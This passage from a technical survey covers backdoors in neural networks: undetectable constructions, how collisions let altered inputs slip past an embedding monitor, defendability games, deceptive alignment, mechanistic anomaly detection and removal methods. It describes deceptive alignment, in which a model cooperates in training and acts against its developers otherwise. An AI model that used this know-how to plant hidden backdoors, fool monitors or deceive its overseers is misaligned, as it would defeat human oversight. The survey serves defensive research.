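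### Why the altered matrix looks honest

Honest matrices have such vectors too. In the example, there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> vectors of 1s and −1s, and each has a chance of roughly 2<sup>−10,000</sup> of bringing all 100 first-layer values this close to zero. An inspector therefore cannot identify a backdoored model by proving that a suitable *z* exists, even though only the malicious trainer knows one.

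The trainer chooses *z* first and then draws *A* from the normal distribution restricted to matrices that map *z* almost to zero. This makes matrices with more suitable vectors slightly more common than they are among honest matrices. If half of all honest matrices had 9 suitable vectors and half had 11, the altered ones would split 45% to 55%, a total variation distance of 0.05. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of suitable vectors varies little between matrices when *m* is much smaller than *n*, and that the distance is of order √(*m*/*n*).

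In the example, the distance is about 0.1, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 15% of backdoored models, however long it runs. The later layers provide no further evidence, because the trainer computes them from *A* in the same way whether or not it plants a backdoor.

This bound holds however long a test runs, but it is weaker than the cryptographic standard in that the distance, which shrinks as *n*/*m* grows, is not negligible. A fast test can exploit it by summing the squares of the matrix's entries. For an honest matrix, the sum averages *mn*, or 1,000,000. Forcing *Az* close to zero removes almost all the variation in one direction from each row, which lowers the average to about 999,900. The sum varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so the test has an advantage of only about 0.03. An inspector with about 2,200 independently produced models from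 one trainer, either all honest or all backdoored, could combine their sums and reduce both error rates to 5%.

### Why outsiders find no collisions

Suppose an outsider finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs. The later layers cannot shrink distances by more than the factor *a*, so the first-layer outputs must also be close. The difference between the inputs is then a non-zero vector of bounded whole numbers that *A* maps close to zero. Earlier work, some of it by the same researchers, showed that an efficient method for finding such vectors would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. If those problems are hard, no outsider can efficiently bring the first-layer difference in the example much below 1.

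The lattice result concerns honest matrices, while the outsider faces an altered one. A distance of 0.1 would not exclude a method that succeeds on 5% of altered matrices and on no honest ones. The proof therefore uses a stricter measure of closeness, the Rényi divergence. Under this measure, a method that succeeds with probability *p* on altered matrices must succeed with probability at least about *p*<sup>2</sup> on honest ones. A 1% success rate on altered matrices would thus imply at least about 0.01% on honest ones, which is still far too high for a problem that is supposed to be hard.

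Backdoor strength, the measure from the previous section, is here the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve divided by the largest difference that the key produces. It is at least of order

2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> / (√(*nm*) × *D*).

In the example, the guaranteed strength is about 10<sup>27</sup>/*D*, and the distortion *D* can be very large in a deep network. Leaky ReLU units, which satisfy the second requirement, pass on positive values and multiply negative ones by a constant, usually 0.01. With that constant, each layer can increase *D* by a factor of 100. Ten layers can therefore reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10<sup>7</sup>, even if the later weight matrices add no distortion. With 14 layers, the bound can fall below 1, where it no longer shows that the key is useful, although it is still just as hard to detect that the model was altered.

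An outsider with unlimited time could find *z* by trying every vector, so the barrier to using the backdoor is computational. Even then, they would lack the information to tell reliably whether a trainer had planted *z*, because an honest matrix would probably contain such a vector too.

The trainer can also prove ownership by revealing the key *z*, which lets anyone check that the model gives nearly equal outputs for 0 and *z*. This works only once, because everyone then knows *z*. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this limit by showing that the trainer knows *z* without revealing it. Triggers also reveal *z*, just as they reveal the secret vector in the random Fourier features construction.

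### The proof-of-concept experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's fixed first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 values. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right on about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The researchers then reduced the images' contrast to make room for an enlarged copy of *z*, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. They report that the embeddings of an original and its altered version can be orders of magnitude closer together than those of two pictures of the same type of clothing.

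The experiment shows that collisions work in a trained network, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size. With *n* = 784 and *m* = 256, the distance estimate is 0.57 and the strength bound is about 0.02, even without distortion. The researchers leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

They also tested how well outsiders can find collisions in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted vectors moved the output by about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The best vectors that three search methods found moved it by 0.03 to 0.13, at least a hundred million times as much. A fourth method, the standard LLL algorithm for lattices, failed on problems with up to 50 inputs unless the planted vector was too extreme.

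At these sizes, an unaltered matrix would almost never contain a vector as good as the planted one, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the altered matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient inspector could do so, but they have not proved it.

### Why collisions matter to a monitor

A monitor that reads embeddings, or any layer after the input, receives almost the same numbers for *x* and *x* + *z*. A box monitor therefore accepts or rejects both, unless a value lies very near the edge of a box. Adding *z* changes each pixel by only 1, which is harmless, but multiples of *z* also produce collisions. In the example with 10,000 inputs, adding 50*z* changes every pixel by 50 levels and still moves the first layer's output by only about 4 × 10<sup>−26</sup>. The monitor would treat a very noisy image as the familiar photograph underneath. A monitor that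 also reads the pixels might detect the noise.

The key holder can add only multiples of one fixed pattern, so the key does not make a house number look like a boot to the monitor. An outsider who can read *A* can do something similar without the key. In the example, *Av* = 0 has 100 equations and 10,000 unknowns, so it has many exact solutions. Rounding a solution to whole numbers introduces an error, but if its entries are typically around 40, the rounded vector moves the first layer's output by only about 290, compared with about 40,000 for a random change of the same size. A monitor that allows for ordinary variation between photographs may miss both the key holder's change and the outsider's. The key's large advantage matters more when software accepts only nearly identical embeddings as a match.

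### Pre-trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 address ordinary image classifiers, which have no fixed random layer and therefore no known distribution of honest weights.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that backdoors can be made computationally undetectable in convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, two common types of image classifier. Like the 2022 construction for random ReLU networks, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Under the proof, efficient white-box tests can still have an advantage that shrinks as the layers become wider but need not be negligible. In experiments on CIFAR-10, triggers succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the networks and datasets tested.

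The honest model in this proof is the pre-trained network with random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such weights do not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that, under a condition on the original network, the noisy version classifies every input as the original does, so a sound detector must accept it. However, a cautious customer could reject any model whose weights appear to contain added noise, whether or not it has a backdoor.

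The experiments also show that the backdoored model loses 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. If the noisy honest model gives the same answers as the original, its accuracy is unchanged, and an inspector who knows that accuracy could distinguish it from the backdoored model with an ordinary test set. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, even a drop of 1.5 points is about five standard errors on 10,000 images. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns layers that grow without limit, but the guarantee does not yet hold at the sizes tested.

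Eggen and colleagues claim that trained networks already contain internal directions that an attacker can use as backdoors. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can distinguish the altered weights from unaltered ones when the inspector has no clean model for comparison. Their attack succeeded consistently on a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer with negligible loss of accuracy, and none of the defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. These failures do not rule out a better efficient test.

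They also describe an earlier construction by Draguns and colleagues for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Outsiders using efficient algorithms cannot find the backdoor's triggers, even with access to the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable. The table compares this construction with the others.

| Construction | Networks covered | Honest model | Assumption | Kind of undetectability |
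|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any | any trained model | one-way functions | proved; negligible advantage for efficient black-box tests |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | one hidden layer | fixed random hidden weights | hard lattice problems | proved; negligible advantage for efficient white-box tests |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU | one hidden layer | fixed random hidden weights | planted clique conjecture | proved; small but not negligible advantage for efficient white-box tests |
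| Draguns and colleagues | transformer language models | ordinary language model | cryptographic hardness | triggers hard to find, but not fully white-box undetectable |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, networks | any | obfuscated after training | indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | proved; negligible advantage for efficient white-box tests |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | any language model | obfuscated after training | the same, plus a steganographic function | proved; negligible advantage for efficient white-box tests |
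| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep, with a compressing first layer and bi-Lipschitz later layers | fixed random first layer | none for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping outsiders from collisions | proved; advantage of order √(*m*/*n*) for all white-box tests, even with unlimited time |
| Choudhary and colleagues | pre-trained image classifiers | pre-trained weights with added noise | hardness of sparse PCA | claimed proof; shrinking but not necessarily negligible advantage for efficient white-box tests |
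| Eggen and colleagues | trained image classifiers | ordinary trained model, unavailable to the inspector | conjecture that no practical test separates the weights | conjectured; measured against selected defences |

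## Detecting a backdoor trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. In the signature construction, for example, no efficient inspector can find a signed input, but a defender who receives one can run the model's own signature check on it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when such a defence is possible in general. Their defender has to judge only the input it receives, not the whole model.

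### The game

The models are functions that label strings of *n* bits 0 or 1, and they all belong to a known class. An attacker and a defender play the following game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger *t*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *g* from the class. It must label *t* differently from *f*, and the inputs on which *f* and *g* disagree may have a total probability of at most ε.
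4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a new random input, or *g* and *t*. The defender must accept *f* with its random input and reject *g* with the trigger.

The defender can read the full description of the function they receive, draw more inputs from D, and label them with that function. They also know ε but have no trusted copy of *f*. If the attacker's *g* breaks the rules, the defender wins whenever they receive *g*.

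The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the worst-case attacker. Against any given attacker, the defender wins with probability 1 minus the average of the false-alarm and miss rates, so a defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

A monitor that examines only the input cannot do better than guessing in this game, because *t* comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The defender has to find out whether the function behaves abnormally on that input.

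### Why the trigger must be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which the functions disagree, and use either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version. The defender could not tell which was which. Christiano and colleagues show that the defence can fail even with a random trigger if the attacker sees it before choosing *f*.

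In their example, each function in the class labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0. Suppose inputs have 20 bits, so there are about a million of them, all equally likely. An attacker who already knows *t* can choose the *f* that labels *t* 1, and a *g* that labels some other random input 1. The two functions disagree on only two inputs in a million. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor from *f* instead of adding one to *g*. In either case, the defender receives a function that labels one random input 1, together with an unrelated random input to check. The defender can therefore only guess, even though the class has a VC dimension of 1.

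In the actual game, the attacker must choose *f* before *t* is drawn. *f* then almost certainly labels *t* as 0, so *g* has to be the function that labels *t* as 1. The defender can reject whenever the function labels the given input as 1, and will be wrong only about once in a million games.

### The statistical theorem

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the VC dimension *d* of the class almost completely determines the best possible confidence. Christiano and colleagues prove that it is

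max(1/2, 1 − *c* × *d*ε),

where *c* stays between two positive constants as *d* grows. Their proof gives a confidence of at least 1 − 15*d*ε and at most 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, except that neither limit falls below one half. For a class of VC dimension 1,000, the limits are:

| Largest share of inputs altered (ε) | Confidence the defender can guarantee | Confidence no defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
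| 0.000001 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.00001 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 50.05% |

A small ε helps the defender because it restricts the attacker. Once ε reaches about 1/*d*, the attacker has enough freedom that the defender can do no better than guess.

### Repeated prediction and a majority vote

The defender predicts how the original function would label the input, then compares this prediction with the received function's label. The prediction relies on a 1994 theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which shows that for any class of VC dimension *d*, *m* − 1 random labelled examples are enough to predict the label of another random input with an error rate of at most *d*/*m*.

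With *d* = 1,000 and ε = 0.000001, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 200,000 random inputs and label them with the received function.
2. Use only these examples to predict the label of the input in hand. The error rate is at most 0.5%.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times with new examples, and reject the input if most predictions differ from the received function's label.

If the received function is *f*, the majority of predictions are wrong on at most 1% of inputs, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. If it is *g*, a sample can mislead the defender if it includes an input on which *f* and *g* disagree. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including one, so it is very unlikely that even a quarter of the 2,000 samples do. The other samples have the same labels that *f* would give them, so they usually lead the defender to predict *f*'s label for *t*. That label differs from *g*'s, so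 the defender rejects. The miss rate is at most about 2%, and the average of the two error rates is at most about 1.5%.

The vote is necessary because larger samples make each prediction more accurate but are also more likely to contain an altered label. With a single prediction, the best sample size is about 45,000 examples, and the same reasoning then guarantees only about 95.5% confidence.

The proof also works only if the trigger is random. The 0.5% error rate is an average over inputs, and the method may get some inputs wrong however often the defender repeats it. A random trigger is rarely one of these, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for such an input.

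A confidence of 98.5% may not be enough in practice, because the game presents a trigger half the time. If only one input in a million were a trigger, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger.

The defender can also smooth out the attacker's change without relearning the function, by drawing a random function from the class and rejecting the input if the drawn function and the received one label it differently. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the received function. If the rate of decay is 1/ε, an attacker who replaces *f* with *g* changes the probability of drawing any given function by at most a factor of about 7.4. Functions near *f* usually agree with *f* about a random trigger, so functions near *g* usually do too.

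This method draws once from a Boltzmann distribution instead of learning over many rounds, and it achieves the same confidence up to a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues hope that engineers could approximate it with little compute, for instance by making small random changes to a network's weights.

### The matching attack

In the proof of the upper limit on confidence, the attacker uses 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each and the last one the remaining probability. The original function labels the last input 0 and each of the others by coin toss. If the trigger is one of the 999 rare inputs, the attacker reverses only the trigger's label.

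A random label is still random after someone reverses it, so when the defender receives a rare input, the function looks the same whether or not the attacker has altered it. The defender can only guess, and a guess is wrong half the time. The trigger is a rare input with probability 0.0999%, so the defender loses at least 0.04995% of games. More computing time would not help, because the defender has no information about which labels the attacker reversed.

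### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1 divided by some polynomial in *n* and 1/δ.

Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable, since the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions. The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model, an idealisation in which all programs can consult a shared table of random bits. A counterexample is a class of 2<sup>*n*</sup> functions whose labels come from separate parts of the table. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so if inputs are equally likely, the attacker cannot find a *g* close to *f*, and the defender can win by accepting everything. The functions are hard to learn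 because a learner has to search 2<sup>*n*</sup> candidates with no pattern to guide it.

In a variant that gives the attacker a valid move, each function's description also includes one exceptional input and its label, so the attacker can make *t* the exception. The defender can still detect the trigger by reading the description and checking whether the current input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that both examples are contrived, and they did not find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest studying logic circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with *n*, which are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

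### Circuits that hide the trigger

Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. The function uses a secret key to assign a random-looking bit to every input. Anyone with the key can "puncture" it at an input *t*. The punctured key gives the correct bit for every other input, but the bit for *t* looks random to an efficient observer who has only the punctured key.

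The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that computes these bits with the full key. The altered function is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key on every input except *t*, where it stores the opposite of the correct bit. The two functions differ only on *t*.

The proof uses an intermediate program to show that an efficient defender cannot distinguish the original program from the altered one. The intermediate program uses the punctured key but stores the correct bit for *t*. It computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the altered program only in the stored bit, and the defender cannot tell whether that bit is correct without information that the punctured key hides. An efficient defender therefore has only a negligible advantage over guessing, even when given *t*.

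The limit for circuits is entirely computational, because a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. If a million bits are enough to describe each circuit, the VC dimension *d* of the class is at most a million. With 128-bit inputs, one altered input is a share ε of about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup> of all inputs, so *d*ε is at most about 3 × 10<sup>−33</sup>.

The attacker obfuscates both the original function and the altered one, which the game allows because the attacker chooses them. As with the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, the result does not apply to a defender who accepts only unobfuscated models.

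### Decision trees and mechanistic defences

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, following a branch after each check until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Christiano and colleagues give a defense for small trees that works when all inputs are equally likely and takes about as long as evaluating one tree on one input. The defender counts how many different bits the tree checks before reaching a leaf and rejects the input if there are too many.

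For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the limit is 16 bits. A random input reaches any given leaf that depends on 17 or more bits with probability at most 1/2<sup>17</sup>, so with at most 1,000 such leaves the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The defender also avoids misses, because the original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as *t* in both. If *t*'s path checks 16 bits in the original tree and *k* in the altered one, these inputs make up at least 1/2<sup>16 + *k*</sup> of the total. The guarantee requires ε to be below 10<sup>−10</sup>, so *k* must be at least 18, which is over the limit, and the defender rejects. If the original path were shorter, the altered path would have to be even longer.

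The defender needs no other inputs for this test. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn small decision trees from random examples alone. A defender could use an existing learner that chooses its own examples, running the tree on each one, but this would take far longer than counting the bits on one path.

A mechanistic defence examines how a function computes its answer. For a logical formula, it could look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values, but a formula that Thomas Read discovered shows why this can fail. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered formula also outputs 1 when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1, so the two disagree only on that input. The obvious way to write the altered formula includes a part that is almost never active. Read's version spreads the condition over many gates,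 so that on random inputs each gate receives every combination of values at least one eighth of the time. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to see the anomaly.

### Triggers that an attacker chooses

In many attacks, the attacker designs the trigger rather than drawing it at random from ordinary inputs. The trigger might be a yellow square on a stop sign, or a valid signature, which an ordinary input almost never carries. The theorem does not guarantee that majority voting catches such triggers, but an OOD detector might flag the yellow square as unusual.

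*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reverses these choices by fixing the distribution and letting the attacker choose the inputs. It proves that a defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension. Neither model is simply harder for the defender, since each allows the attacker a choice that the other does not.

### Deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to act against its developers' wishes when it does not. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the altered function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

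ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε is probably small enough for the statistical theorem to apply. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly comparable to its number of parameters, N. According to the paper, if a deceptive model misbehaved on much more than one input in N, ordinary training would reveal and remove the behaviour, assuming that the training set grows in proportion to N. The constants in the proof require a smaller ε than this. For a VC dimension of one billion, ε must be below about 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> before the theorem guarantees anything better than guessing. However, networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, which would help a defence based on learning.

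The researchers nevertheless doubt that the voting defence would work against deceptive alignment. A deceptive model does not misbehave at random, because its behaviour depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions could have the same problem if deceptive strategies are simpler or more general than cooperative ones.

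They think a mechanistic defence has a better chance of carrying over, since it could look for the part of the model that computes whether it is in training. Obfuscation could prevent this. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function, but researchers already find trained networks very hard to interpret. Unlike the defender in the game, a model's developers can observe the whole training process. In the circuit construction, this would be equivalent to giving the defender the full key, which would let them compute the correct bit for *t* immediately.

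ARC therefore proposes versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations. Another version would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as the trigger meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If it predicts the same picture because someone will tamper with the cameras, the output looks normal but the reason for it has changed.

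*MAD Agenda* points out that this differs from detecting OOD inputs. A model may process an unfamiliar input in the usual way and an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. The defendability game formalizes part of this idea, since its triggers look ordinary and only the function's response to them is abnormal.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. In similar tests, the research group EleutherAI found that detection on non-arithmetic tasks was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, though it had trained both models the same way. Detection worked best where the model's internal activations differed most between normal and anomalous contexts.

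It is also conceptually hard to decide which reasons count as unusual. ARC refers readers interested in objections to its research plans to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. Suppose an AI guard defeats a new kind of burglary by a method it never used in training. The diamond is safe for an unusual reason, so the detector may raise a false alarm. Conversely, a model that cooperates in training only to gain power later might betray its users for the same reason, so a detector could class the betrayal as normal.

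By 2026, ARC had largely turned to a different problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC researcher Mike Winer, describes the current plan to estimate from a network's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, and then train the network to lower that estimate. Sampling is a poor way to estimate such rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves on one input in a trillion would have a 99.9999% chance of passing a million random tests. ARC has an algorithm that, for normally distributed inputs, estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does.

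Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that random weights lack. Winer says analysing an obfuscated network's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans instead to watch training and record each structure as it forms, but Winer acknowledges that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this. He describes mechanistic anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner" and says nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

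## Removing or reconstructing a backdoor

A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Choudhary and colleagues, who designed backdoors to escape detection, recommend that future work focus on such defences. A defender who has already collected triggers can also try to reconstruct the rule that separates them from ordinary inputs. Neither task requires telling an altered model from an honestly trained one, so the undetectability theorems do not rule them out.

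### Why further training may not help

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the suspect model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can make this fail. The attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and never changes under gradient descent, whatever loss the client uses.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight alone would change the loss. The converted network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves every output the same, so all the gradients are zero. Similarly, if a network outputs the median of the outputs of three identical copies, altering one copy does not change the result. The client would notice that training had no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

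### Averaging over noisy copies

The 2022 paper also proposes defending the model with randomised smoothing each time someone uses it. Here the model outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the defender averages its outputs over copies of the input, adding independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy.

Suppose a trigger moves an input by a distance *r*. If *r* is much smaller than σ, noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs have nearly the same distribution. The total variation distance between them is at most about 0.4*r*/σ, so the model's average outputs on them differ by at most about 0.8*r*/σ. (Goldwasser and colleagues state a looser bound, about 3.8*r*/σ.) These bounds hold for any model, however its supplier built it.

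Averaging also blurs correct answers, so the accuracy guarantee needs assumptions about the task. The inputs must be uniform over some region, and the correct answer must be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. With *d* coordinates, the noise moves an input by about σ√*d*. The theorem states that the model's average error rises by at most 2*L*σ√*d*. (The proof sets both the model and the correct function to zero outside the region. If the correct answer is not close to zero at the region's edge, noisy copies that fall outside add an error that the bound omits.)

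With *d* = 10,000, *L* = 0.001 and σ = 1, the error rises by at most 0.2, and a trigger at distance 0.3 can change the average by at most 0.24. But the random Fourier features construction can have triggers of length 6.3 for this *d*. Limiting their effect to 0.25 would require a σ of about 20, which would raise the bound on the added error to 4, a useless bound when answers lie between −1 and 1.

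The number of noisy copies needed does not depend on *d*. About 740 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 74,000 to within 0.01. The defender can also measure the averaged model's accuracy on test data instead of relying on the assumptions about the task. Choosing σ is harder, because an attacker who knows it can use larger triggers. An attacker can also protect a signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise.

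### Querying the model far from the input

Averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs makes them smooth, but they can still be wrong at inputs the attacker selects. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a supplier with a secret list of favoured people. The supplier can make the detector approve a favoured person's tax return and every similar return. These returns are so rare that the detector's overall accuracy hardly changes. Averaging over them gives the same wrong answer because the detector approves them all.

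Their defence instead queries the model at random inputs, where it is usually right, and calculates the answer for the chosen input from the results. This technique, random self-reduction, dates from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. It is easiest to see with a linear function, for which

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, all arithmetic wraps round at 100, and the correct rule is *f*(*x*) = 7*x*. The attacker's model follows this rule except on the five inputs from 40 to 44, where it returns 0. The correct answer for 42 is 294, which wraps round to 94. To recover it, the defender draws a random *r*, say 85:

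1. *x* + *r* is 127, which wraps round to 27. The model returns 89.
2. For *r* itself, the model returns 95.
3. The difference is −6, which wraps round to 94.

*r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so each has a 5% chance of being a corrupted input. One draw therefore gives a wrong answer at most 10% of the time. If the defender makes nine draws and takes the most common answer, the error rate falls below 0.1%. The defender never learns which inputs the attacker corrupted, or whether it corrupted any.

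### What counts as removal

Goldwasser and colleagues define successful removal using what they call canonicalisation, which requires the defender's output to have almost the same distribution whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies. That distribution depends only on the data and the defender's method, so the attacker has almost no influence over the result. The output must also be accurate on average, though it need not be correct on every input.

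The supplied model must already be accurate, which the defender can check on random labelled examples. The correct labels must also belong to a known family of functions, which the defender generally has to assume. Removal must require fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with enough data could otherwise discard the suspect one.

A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local mitigator produces a clean answer for one input at a time, which can be much more efficient. The attacker may choose that input, unlike in the defendability game of Christiano and colleagues.

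### Nearly linear and nearly polynomial labels

The subtraction trick fails for inputs spread uniformly over a ball. The point *x* + *r* may lie outside the ball, and its distribution depends on *x*, so an attacker could corrupt the points the defender is likely to query. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through *x* so that each point, taken alone, is uniform over the ball. A linear function has a constant slope along that line, so its values at the two points determine its value at *x*.

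For example, suppose the two points are at distances 0.8 and 0.9 from *x*, and the model returns 2.6 and 2.8. The slope is 2, so the value at *x* is 1. If the model's outputs are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the calculated value is off by 0.17. Errors are magnified more in high dimensions, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of all random points are more than 99.3% of the way from the centre to the surface, so the two points are usually at very similar distances from *x*.

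The theorem therefore requires great precision. For an answer within δ of the linear function at every input, the correct labels must be within δ/(20*d*) of that function on at least 99% of inputs, where *d* is the number of coordinates. The model's answers must be equally close to the labels, also on at least 99% of inputs. With 100 coordinates and δ = 0.1, both must be within 0.00005. The defender repeats the calculation with new pairs of points and takes the median, which removes the effect of the few corrupted pairs.

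This local mitigator needs no labelled examples, while learning a new linear function needs a number of them proportional to *d*. The number of queries does not depend on *d*, but the published algorithm uses thousands of pairs of points even for moderate confidence. Ordinary regression would be simpler unless *d* is large or labels are scarce. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ. A second version removes this bias by comparing the model with labelled examples, if the noise in the correct labels is random.

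For a polynomial of degree *k*, the defender draws *k* + 1 points on the line. The magnification is then of order (*dk*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 160,000 for a quadratic in 100 dimensions if we ignore constants. Some magnification is unavoidable. In 10,000 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − |*x*|<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup> equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball but is below 0.0001 on all but about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> of its volume. A model that always returns 0 is extremely accurate whether the correct function is this polynomial or zero, so the defender cannot learn the right answer at the centre by querying the model.

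### Fourier-heavy functions

The global mitigator applies when inputs are strings of bits, written as 1 and −1, and every string is equally likely. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of parities, which in this notation are products of some of the bits. For example, the majority of three bits *a*, *b* and *c* is

½*a* + ½*b* + ½*c* − ½*abc*.

A function is Fourier-heavy at level τ if each of its non-zero weights is at least τ in size. For example, the majority function is heavy at level ½. Shallow decision trees and functions of only a few bits are also heavy.

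The defender queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to list the parities with large weights. An attacker cannot add a false parity to this list or hide a true one without making the model too inaccurate to qualify. The defender then discards the model and estimates new weights for the listed parities from clean labelled examples. The list is almost certainly the same for every qualifying model, so the total variation distance between the results for an honest model and a backdoored one is negligible.

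Using the mitigator can be much faster than learning from scratch. For decision trees of depth log<sub>2</sub> *d*, it runs in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions of log<sub>2</sub> *d* unknown bits from random examples. However, the supplied model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)<sup>2</sup>, which is about 0.17% for the majority of three bits. For trees of depth log<sub>2</sub> *d* on 100 bits, where τ is 0.02, the limit is about three errors in a million.

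### How far these functions are from deployed networks

The tasks of deployed image classifiers and language models do not meet these conditions. Photographs and sentences are not uniformly distributed over a ball or over all bit strings, and their correct labels are not known to be close to a low-degree polynomial or a few parities. To protect an image classifier in the same way, a defender would need a formula that computes the label of any photograph from the labels of random ones.

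A defender with black-box access must assume something about the task. If the supplied model is correct on every input, the defender is learning a function with the help of queries. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2009 that, when the distribution of inputs can be anything, such queries do not make learning substantially easier than random examples do, so removal has no substantial advantage over training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader families of functions that occur in real data allow random self-reduction, and whether a defender could do better by reading the weights.

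### When a trigger rule arrives through labels

Removal by random self-reduction requires structure in the correct labels but no examples of triggers. Kaneko instead considers a defender who has many triggers and wants to learn the rule behind them to recognise new ones. Kaneko's result comes from a single-author preprint of October 2026, which other researchers have had little time to check.

The attacker has a rule that marks each input as a trigger or not. In Kaneko's definition of a poisoning attack, this rule affects training only through labels. The attacker draws *m* inputs from some distribution, pairs the triggers with a target response and the others with ordinary responses, and trains a model on them. Installation succeeds if, on new inputs from the same distribution, the model gives the target response to most triggers and to few other inputs.

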